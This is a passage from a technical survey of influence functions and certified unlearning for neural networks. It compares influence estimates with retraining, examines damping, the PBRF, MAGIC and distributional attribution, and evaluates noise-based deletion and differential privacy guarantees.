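The formula can also mispredict when a network fits every training example exactly. Under the squared error, every example's gradient is then zero, so the formula predicts that removing any example changes nothing. That prediction is correct if retraining starts from $\hat w$, which is still a minimum after the removal. But a network trained from scratch without a mislabelled photograph need not reproduce the wrong label, so the photograph may have had a large effect on the model.

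### Damping

Koh and Liang handle zero and negative eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ with damping, which adds a constant $\delta$ to every eigenvalue, replacing $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \delta I)^{-1}$. This amounts to adding a penalty $\frac{\delta}{2}\|w - \hat w\|^2$ that keeps the retrained weights near the old ones. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that damping also resembles training for only a limited number of steps.

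We can check this on a quadratic. Start at $\hat w$, remove an example, and take $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Along a direction of curvature $a$, and ignoring the removed example's own curvature, the weights move by

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta a)^t}{a}\cdot\frac{g}{n},$$

where $g$ is the component of the removed example's gradient in that direction. The table gives the factor that multiplies $g/n$ for 1,000 steps of size 0.1.

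| Curvature $a$ | 1,000 more steps | Formula without damping | Formula with damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0 | 100 | undefined | 100 |
| −0.005 | 130 | −200 | 200 |
| −0.02 | 319 | −50 | −100 |

The damped formula comes close to the real change after 1,000 steps where the curvature is zero or positive. Where the curvature is negative, the undamped formula gives the change the wrong sign, because it solves for a stationary point that gradient descent moves away from. Damping corrects the sign only if $\delta$ is larger than the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue.

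Making all of the Hessian's eigenvalues positive can require a lot of damping. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a most negative eigenvalue of about −5 in an image network whose regularisation was of order 0.0001. A damping term $\delta$ above 5 would make the estimate nearly the same for curvatures of 0 and 1, which discards most of the Hessian's contribution. Many later methods avoid negative eigenvalues by using the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has none, but they still need damping for its zero eigenvalues.

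The inverse is also too large to compute for most networks. Koh and Liang approximate its product with a gradient using the series

$$H^{-1} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (I - H)^i,$$

which needs only Hessian–vector products. The series converges if every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2, so they scale the loss down first. No scaling helps with a negative eigenvalue, which makes the terms grow without limit.

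### Tests against retraining

Most tests report a correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the two, while Spearman's compares only their rankings. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none.

Koh and Liang first tested a model that satisfies the assumptions, logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. They picked a test digit that the model misclassified and removed, one at a time, the 500 training digits with the largest estimated influence on it. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

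They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential examples, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by training for 30,000 more steps from the existing weights, not by retraining from scratch.

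They also tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - s)$ has a kink at $s = 1$ and zero second derivative everywhere else. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Replacing the hinge with a smooth approximation inside the formula, while keeping the trained weights, raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects to 0.95, so kinks are easy to repair, at least for linear models.

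Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and reached a pessimistic conclusion. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, using networks small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay but 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it and increased the sharpness. Replacing the exact inverse with the series approximation made only a small difference, so the approximation was not the main source of error.

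For larger networks, the 40 training examples with the largest estimated influence were removed, and training continued for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table shows Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
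| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, weight decay always raises the correlation and deeper networks have lower correlations, as the theory suggests. On CIFAR-10, weight decay lowers the correlation for three of the five networks. With only 40 examples, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be chance, so the small differences in the table mean little. In the small network, the correlation also falls sharply when the training examples have ordinary rather than very high influence scores.

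On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues removed 50 examples for each of two test images, and the correlations between predicted and measured changes in loss were below 0.15. But they also questioned whether retraining can reliably measure the effect of removing a single image. When they trained the original ResNet-50 for two more passes on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image out of 1.2 million probably changes the loss far less than that. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

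Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris tests 50 times for each network. They found that width and depth had no significant effect on the accuracy of influence estimates, even though sharpness rose with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found. However, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for its weights. With the lower layers fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the top layer's weights, so their test avoids much of the non-convexity that depth introduces.

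They also criticised the way researchers measure the accuracy of influence estimates. In one example, two networks had the same Spearman correlation of 0.85, although the predicted changes were close to the real ones in only one of them. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. Their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still showed the accuracy of the estimates falling sharply in larger networks, and only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation between predicted and real changes. The Iris trend is therefore doubtful, but the finding that influence estimates are poor for larger networks still holds.

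### Which question does the formula answer?

To find where the mismatch comes from, Bae and colleagues moved from full retraining to the influence estimate in five stages and measured how much the network's outputs changed at each stage.

The first change replaces a cold start, which retrains from the original initial weights, with a warm start from the trained weights. This would make no difference if the minimum were unique. The second change adds the damping penalty. The third deals with networks that have not converged, whose weights would change with further training even if no example were removed. To remove that effect, it replaces the training objective with one that the current weights already minimise. The fourth makes the linear approximation, and the fifth solves the resulting equations approximately.

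The first three changes accounted for most of the mismatch in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to a two-layer transformer. Non-convergence contributed most in the transformer, whose training was stopped early to avoid overfitting. The linear approximation and the solver contributed much less, typically by a factor of ten or more.

They concluded that the formula accurately answers a different question. Its answer approximates the weights that minimise

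$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(w, \hat w) - \frac{1}{n} f(w; z) + \frac{\delta}{2}\|w - \hat w\|^2.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from its current value. For the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The minimiser therefore raises the loss on $z$ while keeping the other predictions and the weights close to their current values. Bae and colleagues call this minimiser the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

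For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, they removed random training examples and compared the influence estimates with all three alternatives. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
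| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The values in the first column are no better than guessing would give. Those in the last column are high partly by construction, because the PBRF differs from retraining in the same ways as influence functions do, except for the linear approximation and the solver. They still show that the algebra is sound, which the earlier tests had left in doubt. Agreement with the PBRF is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, where Bae and colleagues found it useful, but it doesn't show what the model would have been like without the example in its training set.

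### Diverging training runs

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence methods and concluded that four of them can be repaired. The formula does not require convexity. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly changed objective has a stationary point nearby, and the formula approximates its position. If the Hessian is singular, one can hold the weights fixed along the flat directions. The more serious difficulty is that retraining is not guaranteed to reach the nearby point.

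To follow the path, they differentiated training itself. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights at step $t$ as the weight given to example $z$ falls. For SGD on single examples,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\, g_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current example, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $z$ if SGD draws it at that step and zero otherwise. An earlier method, TracIn, adds up the effects of the individual steps but leaves out the factor $I - \eta H_t$, which carries each effect forward. The stability proofs apply the same factor to the distance between two runs, so $r_t$ can grow exponentially too.

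The last assumption is that $r_t$ stays small enough for a linear prediction to be accurate. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by continuing training from a checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples and the same batch order. They used BERT on sentiment classification and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The distance from the unaltered run grew exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, at a higher rate at first and a lower one later. In the slower phase for BERT, the fitted rates were between 30 and 130. At a rate of 30, the distance doubles each time that sum grows by 0.023.

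Hardt and colleagues found that the separation grew sub-linearly, but they trained from scratch and changed a single example, whereas this test applied the change at every step. The rate of separation therefore depends heavily on the experimental setup.

In a second test, Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of one training example at a time and compared the influence scores with the changes in test loss as training continued. For BERT, the correlation was high for the first few steps, then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and also declined. They therefore recommend using influence scores only to predict the effects of brief further training. In one application, they tried to correct wrong predictions by taking at most 50 training steps on relabelled influential examples. For BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but for the ResNet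 it raised the success rate by only about 2 per cent.

The scores in this test came from the starting weights alone. Their decline shows that a single Hessian or gradient doesn't describe a long training run, but a derivative that follows the whole run might still do better.

### Treating the solution as a set

Wang and colleagues also used the approach behind their stability result for sets of minima to estimate the new weights. They replace the inverse Hessian with the pseudo-inverse, which they compute by solving a least-squares problem. This gives one direction in which the weights can move to reach the new set of minima, and adding any flat direction to it also leads there.

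Wang and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-56 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by altering images rather than removing them. Altering ten images raised the loss on them to 0.0045, and moving the weights by the estimated amount lowered it to 0.00006. The new weights therefore fit the altered images, but many other changes to the weights would also fit them. The estimated change in the weights was about 3.5 times as large as the change from retraining. The method also worked less well for larger alterations. When the alteration was 2 per cent of the size of the data, the loss fell only from 3.35 to 1.9.

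Knowing the set of minima is even less useful for predicting the final model when an example is removed. Deleting an example from a perfectly fitted training set removes a constraint, so the old minima remain and new ones appear. The minimum that training reaches depends on the optimisation path.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, follow the path exactly. They fix the initial weights and the order of the batches, so that the final model depends only on the weight given to each training example. They then compute the derivative of a test loss with respect to all these weights at once, working backwards from the end of training. For SGD with batches of $m$ examples, the calculation starts with $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the test loss at the final weights, and repeats

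$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}.$$

Each time example $z$ appears in a batch, removing it adds $\frac{\eta}{m}\nabla f(w_t; z)\cdot\Delta_{t+1}$ to the predicted change in the test loss. The calculation does not require an inverse Hessian, parameters at a minimum, or convexity.

To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness and ranked the subsets by test loss. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodelling score, was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the data removed, compared with about 0.25 for an existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, the score was 0.97 with 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data removed, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions were also the right size, which Spearman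 correlation doesn't measure.

These results are much better than any inverse-Hessian method has achieved on networks of this size, but the method only predicts what one particular run would have produced. Averaging over many runs would predict the behaviour of a newly trained model, but would take many times the computation. These results also come from removing 1 per cent of the data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, which has a much larger effect than removing a single image. The predictions became less accurate as the removed subsets grew towards 20 per cent of the data, because they are still linear.

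The method also needs training to be smooth, in the sense that a small change in an example's weight has a roughly proportional effect on the final model. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures fail this condition. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. This remedy is consistent with the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, in which small changes to the network's weights mattered most at the very start of training.

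*MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the predictions are valid depends on the training recipe. Over a full run, $\Delta_t$ grew too large for the computer's number format because the calculation carries it through every step without rescaling.

Computation time is another limit, because each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training. The older methods need a lot of computation up front but can then handle many test examples with little more. A single backward pass does cover every possible subset of removed training data, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to a matrix of influences for many test examples together.

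### Predicting a distribution of models

Training with different random seeds gives different models, so removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that a method should predict this change in distribution instead of the outcome of one run. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A near-zero correlation between predicted and measured effects may mean only that the effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between seeds. They show that common methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well when there are enough runs.

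Removing data can also change the distribution of predictions across training runs while barely changing their average. In a small regression problem, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that ranks examples by their average effect would miss that data point.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also explain why the influence formula sometimes works without convexity. If training converges to a minimum, the recursion for $r_t$ converges too. With full-batch gradient descent, $g_t$ is the gradient on $z$ divided by $n$ at every step, and the limit satisfies $H r = \nabla f(\hat w; z)/n$. If $H$ is invertible, solving for $r$ gives the influence formula. For SGD, they prove that $r_t$ approaches the same formula with the pseudo-inverse of $H$, plus a component along the flat directions that depends on the training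 path.

The proof replaces strong convexity with other conditions. The Hessian and the removed example's gradient must be bounded and Lipschitz, and that gradient must have no component along the flat directions. Step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, such as $1/t$, and the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues must stay a fixed distance from zero. Meterez and colleagues measured a language model's spectrum and found that it falls off gradually towards zero, which makes the last condition doubtful for such models. If training approaches a saddle point, $r_t$ diverges. In a test on a small regression dataset, the correlation between the formula and the derivative through training reached about 0.9 late in training.

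*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian. The method samples many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measures how the losses on a training example and a test example vary together. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, removing the training example should raise the loss on the test example. This covariance exists even when the Hessian is singular, and the method scales to models with billions of weights. It performs as well as the best classical influence functions, but those predicted the results of retraining poorly in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests.

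### Language models in 2026

Large language models combine most of these difficulties. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists singular or negative curvature and incomplete convergence among them. It also notes that leave-one-out retraining is highly sensitive to randomness and can miss effects that appear only when a group of examples is removed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples.

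Even measuring the true effect of removing data takes many training runs. To average out the randomness, *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of only 1,024 text sequences and trained GPT-2 small with 50 seeds. This took 2,550 training runs, so doing the same for a large model's full training set is impractical.

Researchers therefore often rely on benchmarks that need less computation, and these give conflicting results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25, a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

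## What happens to guarantees about deleting data and about privacy?

European Union data-protection law gives people a right to erasure, and they can ask a company to delete their data even after it has trained a model on that data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered one company to delete both its users' data and the models it had built from that data. Retraining without the deleted data removes its influence completely, but can take weeks for a large model. Certified unlearning replaces retraining with a quick correction to the model, along with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model.

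Let $O$ be any set of possible final weights. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if

$$\Pr[\text{corrected weights} \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained weights} \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure leakage, and have nothing to do with the stability constant and the damping of earlier sections. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, no outcome is more than 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other, apart from a probability of one in 100,000. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts with even odds on which model this is can become at most 73 per cent sure.

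Even if a correction brings a model's weights close to those from retraining without a deleted example, the weights can still reveal that the example was used. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each training example has its own weight, which no other example affects. If the correction leaves that weight small but not zero, anyone who inspects the model can tell that the example was in the training data. The correction therefore needs random noise to hide the remaining error.

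### One Newton step plus noise

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, start with the influence formula from the previous section, but take the Hessian $H$ over the retained data only. If $\hat w$ are the trained weights and $U$ is the set of $m$ deleted examples, the corrected weights are

$$\bar w = \hat w + \frac{1}{n - m}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z \in U}\nabla f(\hat w; z).$$

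Suppose every example's loss has gradients of length at most $L$, strong convexity $\gamma$ and a Lipschitz Hessian with constant $\rho$. At $\hat w$, the gradient of the retained objective has length at most $mL/(n-m)$. The curvature is at least $\gamma$, so the retrained minimum lies within

$$d = \frac{mL}{\gamma(n - m)}$$

of $\hat w$. Over that distance the quadratic approximation gets the gradient wrong by at most $\frac{1}{2}\rho d^2$. Dividing by the curvature again turns this into an error in the weights of at most $\rho d^2/(2\gamma)$. If $m$ is at most half of $n$, this is no more than the bound of Sekhari and colleagues,

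$$\Delta = \frac{2\rho L^2 m^2}{\gamma^3 n^2}.$$

Two of the three powers of $1/\gamma$ come from the squared distance and one from the inverse Hessian. To hide an error of $\Delta$, they add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

The table shows this calculation for deleting one of 50,000 examples, with $L = \rho = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a million weights.

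| $\gamma$ | Bound on the distance to the retrained minimum | Bound on the error after correction | Noise per weight | Length of the whole noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.0039 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3,900 |

Lowering $\gamma$ by a factor of ten multiplies the noise by a thousand. At $\gamma = 0.001$, no two allowed settings of the weights can be more than $2L/\gamma = 2{,}000$ apart, so the noise vector is longer than the region containing the model is wide. The correction's error bound is also 40 times 0.02, the bound on the distance the correction was meant to close. Leaving the weights alone and adding enough noise to cover that distance would be better. With these constants, the correction stops being worthwhile once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.006.

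Using the values of $L$ and $\rho$ that Kuzborskij and Lampert measured on their small MNIST network would make the noise another 24 million times larger.

Guo and colleagues put the noise in the training loss instead, as a random linear term, and measure the error by how far the gradient is from zero after the correction. For a linear classifier with weight decay $\mu$, which here supplies all the guaranteed curvature, their bound on that gradient is

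$$\frac{4\rho L^2}{\mu^2(n-1)}.$$

The objective is a sum over examples with curvature at least $\mu(n-1)$. Dividing the gradient bound by this curvature bounds the distance in the weights, which again scales as $1/\mu^3$. For least squares the Hessian is constant, so $\rho = 0$ and one Newton step removes the example exactly, without noise. For other losses, the bounds add up over successive deletions, and the certificate no longer holds once their total exceeds what the noise can mask.

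When all the assumptions hold, the noise shrinks as $1/n^2$, which gives unlearning an advantage over methods that protect every example in advance. Sekhari and colleagues prove that unlearning can delete about $n/d^{1/4}$ examples from a model with $d$ weights before the test loss rises noticeably, compared with $n/d^{1/2}$ for those methods. With $n = 50{,}000$ and a million weights, that is about 1,600 examples compared with 50, ignoring constants. But their algorithm has to store the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model of this size.

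*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that even for convex models, when there are about as many weights as examples, deleting one example with a single Newton step needs so much noise that it damages the model. Two steps need far less noise. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) repeats the step until it converges and shapes the noise to the Hessian, but its worked example is a linear model with a penalty. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) sets the noise according to the example being deleted. When training is noisy, it has a full certificate only for ridge regression (least squares with weight decay).

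### Damping and bounded weights

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, drop convexity but keep smoothness and the Lipschitz Hessian. They confine the weights to a ball of radius $R$ during training, and damp the Hessian by a constant $\alpha$ larger than its norm. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue before damping, the corrected weights are within

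$$\frac{2R(\rho R + \alpha)}{\alpha + \lambda_{\min}}$$

of the retrained ones. When $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero or negative, as it is for most deep networks, this is never below $2R$. But $2R$ is the width of the ball, so the original and retrained weights were already within $2R$ of each other before any correction. The theorem removes the convexity assumption by giving up the benefit of the Newton step.

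In experiments with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with $R = 20$, the computed bound fell from 35,078 without damping to 43.8 at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, close to its lower limit of 40. The measured distance to the retrained network was 26.5 without damping and 26.2 at every other setting. At $\alpha = 10{,}000$ the correction hardly moves the weights, so 26.2 is essentially the original network's distance from the retrained one, and no setting brought the corrected network noticeably closer.

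Test scores barely fell when Zhang and colleagues deleted 1,000 examples. The score dropped from 97.5 to 97.4 for a three-layer network on MNIST, and from 93.3 to 92.9 for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on photographs of house numbers. It stayed at 83.0 on CIFAR-10. They kept these scores by choosing a small amount of noise first and calculating the guarantee afterwards. For that calculation, they set both Lipschitz constants to 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$ to 0 by hand.

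The resulting $\varepsilon$ was between 100 and 5,000, and $\delta$ was between 0.1 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the two probabilities may differ by a factor of $10^{43}$, and at $\delta = 1$ every algorithm satisfies the definition. Certifying $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ with an error of 40 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 194 to each weight, in a network whose entire weight vector has a norm of at most 20.

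On CIFAR-10, the corrected network scored 87.8 on the deleted images, compared with 88.0 for the original and 82.7 for a retrained one. The first two scores varied by three or four points between seeds, but this measure shows little sign that the correction removed the images' influence.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumption about the loss. They shorten the trained weight vector to length at most $C_0$, then fine-tune on the retained data for $T$ steps, clipping each gradient to length $C_1$ and adding Gaussian noise to every weight.

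The proof compares this run with one that starts from a retrained model. The two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. In a proof based on smoothness, each step could multiply the distance by $1 + \eta\beta$. With clipping, a step can add at most $2\eta C_1$, whatever the curvature, while the noise hides part of the gap. Without weight decay, it is enough to add noise with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + \eta C_1 T)^2$$

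at each step. None of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ appears. Earlier methods for non-convex losses needed to know $\beta$, and Koloskova and colleagues point out that the noise in one of them, *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), grows exponentially with it.

The number of weights limits noisy fine-tuning, because noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Koloskova and colleagues therefore tested very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They deleted a random tenth of the data at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. On CIFAR-10 their method reached 40 per cent accuracy in 10 passes over the data, while retraining took 18 passes. It reached 50 per cent in 23 passes, while retraining took 30. They also froze a ResNet-18 trained on public images, and trained and unlearned only a three-layer network on top. This reached 60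 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

It is doubtful that much of the original network survives. In the CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, the step size is 0.01 and the weight decay is 50, so every step halves the weights. After 30 steps, the original weights' direct contribution has shrunk by a factor of a billion. Each step also adds a noise vector of length about 35, while a clipped gradient moves the weights by at most 0.1. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network had kept useful information. The arithmetic suggests instead that it was nearly pure noise by then, and that noise of this size happened to be a good starting point.

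A general argument supports this. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, observe that such a certificate covers every starting point, including random weights. If unlearning from the trained model misses a target accuracy with probability $p$, the same steps from random weights miss it with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + 2\delta$. That is about 2.7 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is negligible. The procedure would therefore train a new network almost as reliably, so it can't be much faster than the best way of retraining.

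They also show what happens at a larger size. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, noisy fine-tuning cut test accuracy from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Their remedy has two parts:

- They split the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. The noise on each weight stays the same, but each disturbance is smaller and the network can partly recover in between.
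- They replace the worst-case gap $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, taken from ten pairs of training runs.

When Dolgova and Stich deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 83.4 per cent test accuracy, against 86.1 for retraining, and the deletion took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. But the certificate now depends on the estimated distance. Ten pairs of runs cannot show that the true distance exceeds the estimate only once in 100,000 times, the scale of the $\delta$ they use. They say the estimate has to be redone when the kind of deletion changes, and they treat the guarantee as conditional on the estimate.

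Attacks on these methods have found little evidence of leakage so far. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested the weight-clipping variant from Koloskova and colleagues, using an attack's success to compute a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. That bound stayed near zero throughout the noisy phase. This is consistent with the certificate, but a stronger attack might still find a leak.

### Privacy when every step is visible

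Differential privacy limits in advance what a trained model reveals about any one example. It requires the inequality above to hold for models trained on two neighbouring datasets. If training satisfies it, a company can delete one example and leave the model unchanged, because the unlearning guarantee already holds.

The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to length at most $C$, sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. The usual privacy analysis assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. Given those weights, replacing one example changes the next sum by at most $2C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. The proof adds up the privacy loss from each step without tracking how a change spreads through later steps, so the guarantee doesn't depend on curvature and holds for any network.

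This generality requires a lot of noise. With full-batch training, 10,000 steps leak as much as one step with a hundredth of the noise. Protecting a group of examples requires even more noise. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Koloskova and colleagues, DP-SGD never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy in 50 passes over the data, even with a much weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$.

### Hiding the intermediate weights

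A company usually releases only the final weights, so the usual accounting may overstate the leakage. Suppose one example shifts the weights by some amount early in training, and the example never appears again. Every later step adds fresh noise with standard deviation $s$ and multiplies the shift by a factor $c$. On a one-dimensional quadratic, the final weights hide the shift as well as a single dose of noise with variance

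$$s^2\left(1 + c^{-2} + c^{-4} + \dots + c^{-2T}\right)$$

would have done at the start. If the loss is convex and the step size small enough, $c$ is at most 1, so the variance grows at least in proportion to $T$ and the leakage falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the loss curves downward, $c$ is above 1 and the sum stops growing. At $c = 1.1$, the noise of all the steps together, including the first, is never worth more than 2.4 times the first dose alone. At $c = 3$, the worst case at the edge of stability, it is worth at most 1.06 times the first dose.

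Releasing only the final weights, and not the intermediate ones, can be proved to leak less private information when the loss is smooth and convex. According to *It's Our Loss* (2024), the original 2018 proof covered a single pass over the data with a smooth convex loss, and later work extended it to many passes for smooth, strongly convex losses. *It's Our Loss* constructs a non-convex loss for which the final weights leak exactly as much as all the intermediate weights. No theorem that covers every loss can therefore improve on the usual accounting for DP-SGD, which assumes that the intermediate weights are visible. The construction is a worst case and doesn't show that ordinary networks leak this much.

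*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that hiding the intermediate weights doesn't reduce privacy leakage when batches are large relative to the noise. When batches are small, hiding the weights seems to help somewhat, but the leakage levels off at a positive constant instead of falling towards zero as in the convex case.

Some of the benefit returns if training also keeps the weights within a bounded region, which limits how far apart two runs can drift. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) needs strong convexity for its unlearning guarantee. It reports that a follow-up proof removed the convexity assumption for the differential privacy of projected noisy SGD, but not for unlearning.

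The weight-clipping variant of Koloskova and colleagues covers unlearning with any loss. Each step clips the weights to a ball of radius $R$ and adds noise, which multiplies $\delta$ by a factor below 1 while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and noise of standard deviation $2R$ on each weight, the factor is 0.13, and six steps bring $\delta$ from 1 to below $10^{-5}$. With a standard deviation of $R/5$, the factor is so close to 1 that this takes about 12 million steps. Even then, in a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector added at each step is about 28 times as long as the ball's radius.

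## Which weaker assumptions fit neural networks better?

Clipping and noise avoid the shape assumptions by changing the training algorithm. One can instead keep the algorithm and weaken the assumptions. $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness relaxes smoothness, and the bounds for homogeneous networks relax the bounded-gradient assumption. Most other proposals replace strong convexity, the assumption that deep networks violate most thoroughly.

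### Large gradients wherever the loss is large

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant $\mu > 0$ requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(F(w) - F^*\big),$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest value of the training objective. Strong convexity implies the PL condition, but a function can satisfy it and still have flat directions and infinitely many minima. It can't have a saddle point or a poor local minimum, because the gradient may vanish only where the loss is lowest.

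For the two-weight network, the squared gradient is $(ab-1)^2(a^2+b^2)$, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2 = (a^2 + b^2)\,f.$$

The condition therefore holds at each point with constant $a^2 + b^2$. This constant is at least 2 on the curve of minima and at least 0.83 within a distance of 0.5 from it, even though every disc around a minimum contains points of negative curvature. The condition fails at the origin, where the constant is zero. A run that starts with $b = -a$ converges to the origin, where the loss is 1/2.

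The PL condition is enough for fast training. If $F$ is $\beta$-smooth and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, then by the descent lemma, each gradient descent step multiplies $F - F^*$ by at most $1 - \eta\mu$, as under strong convexity.

It also limits how much a model's loss on one example depends on having trained on that example. Let $w$ minimise $F$, and let $v$ minimise $F_-$, the average loss over the other $n - 1$ examples. Since $nF = (n-1)F_- + f(\cdot\,; z)$,

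$$f(v; z) - f(w; z) = n\,[F(v) - F(w)] + (n-1)\,[F_-(w) - F_-(v)].$$

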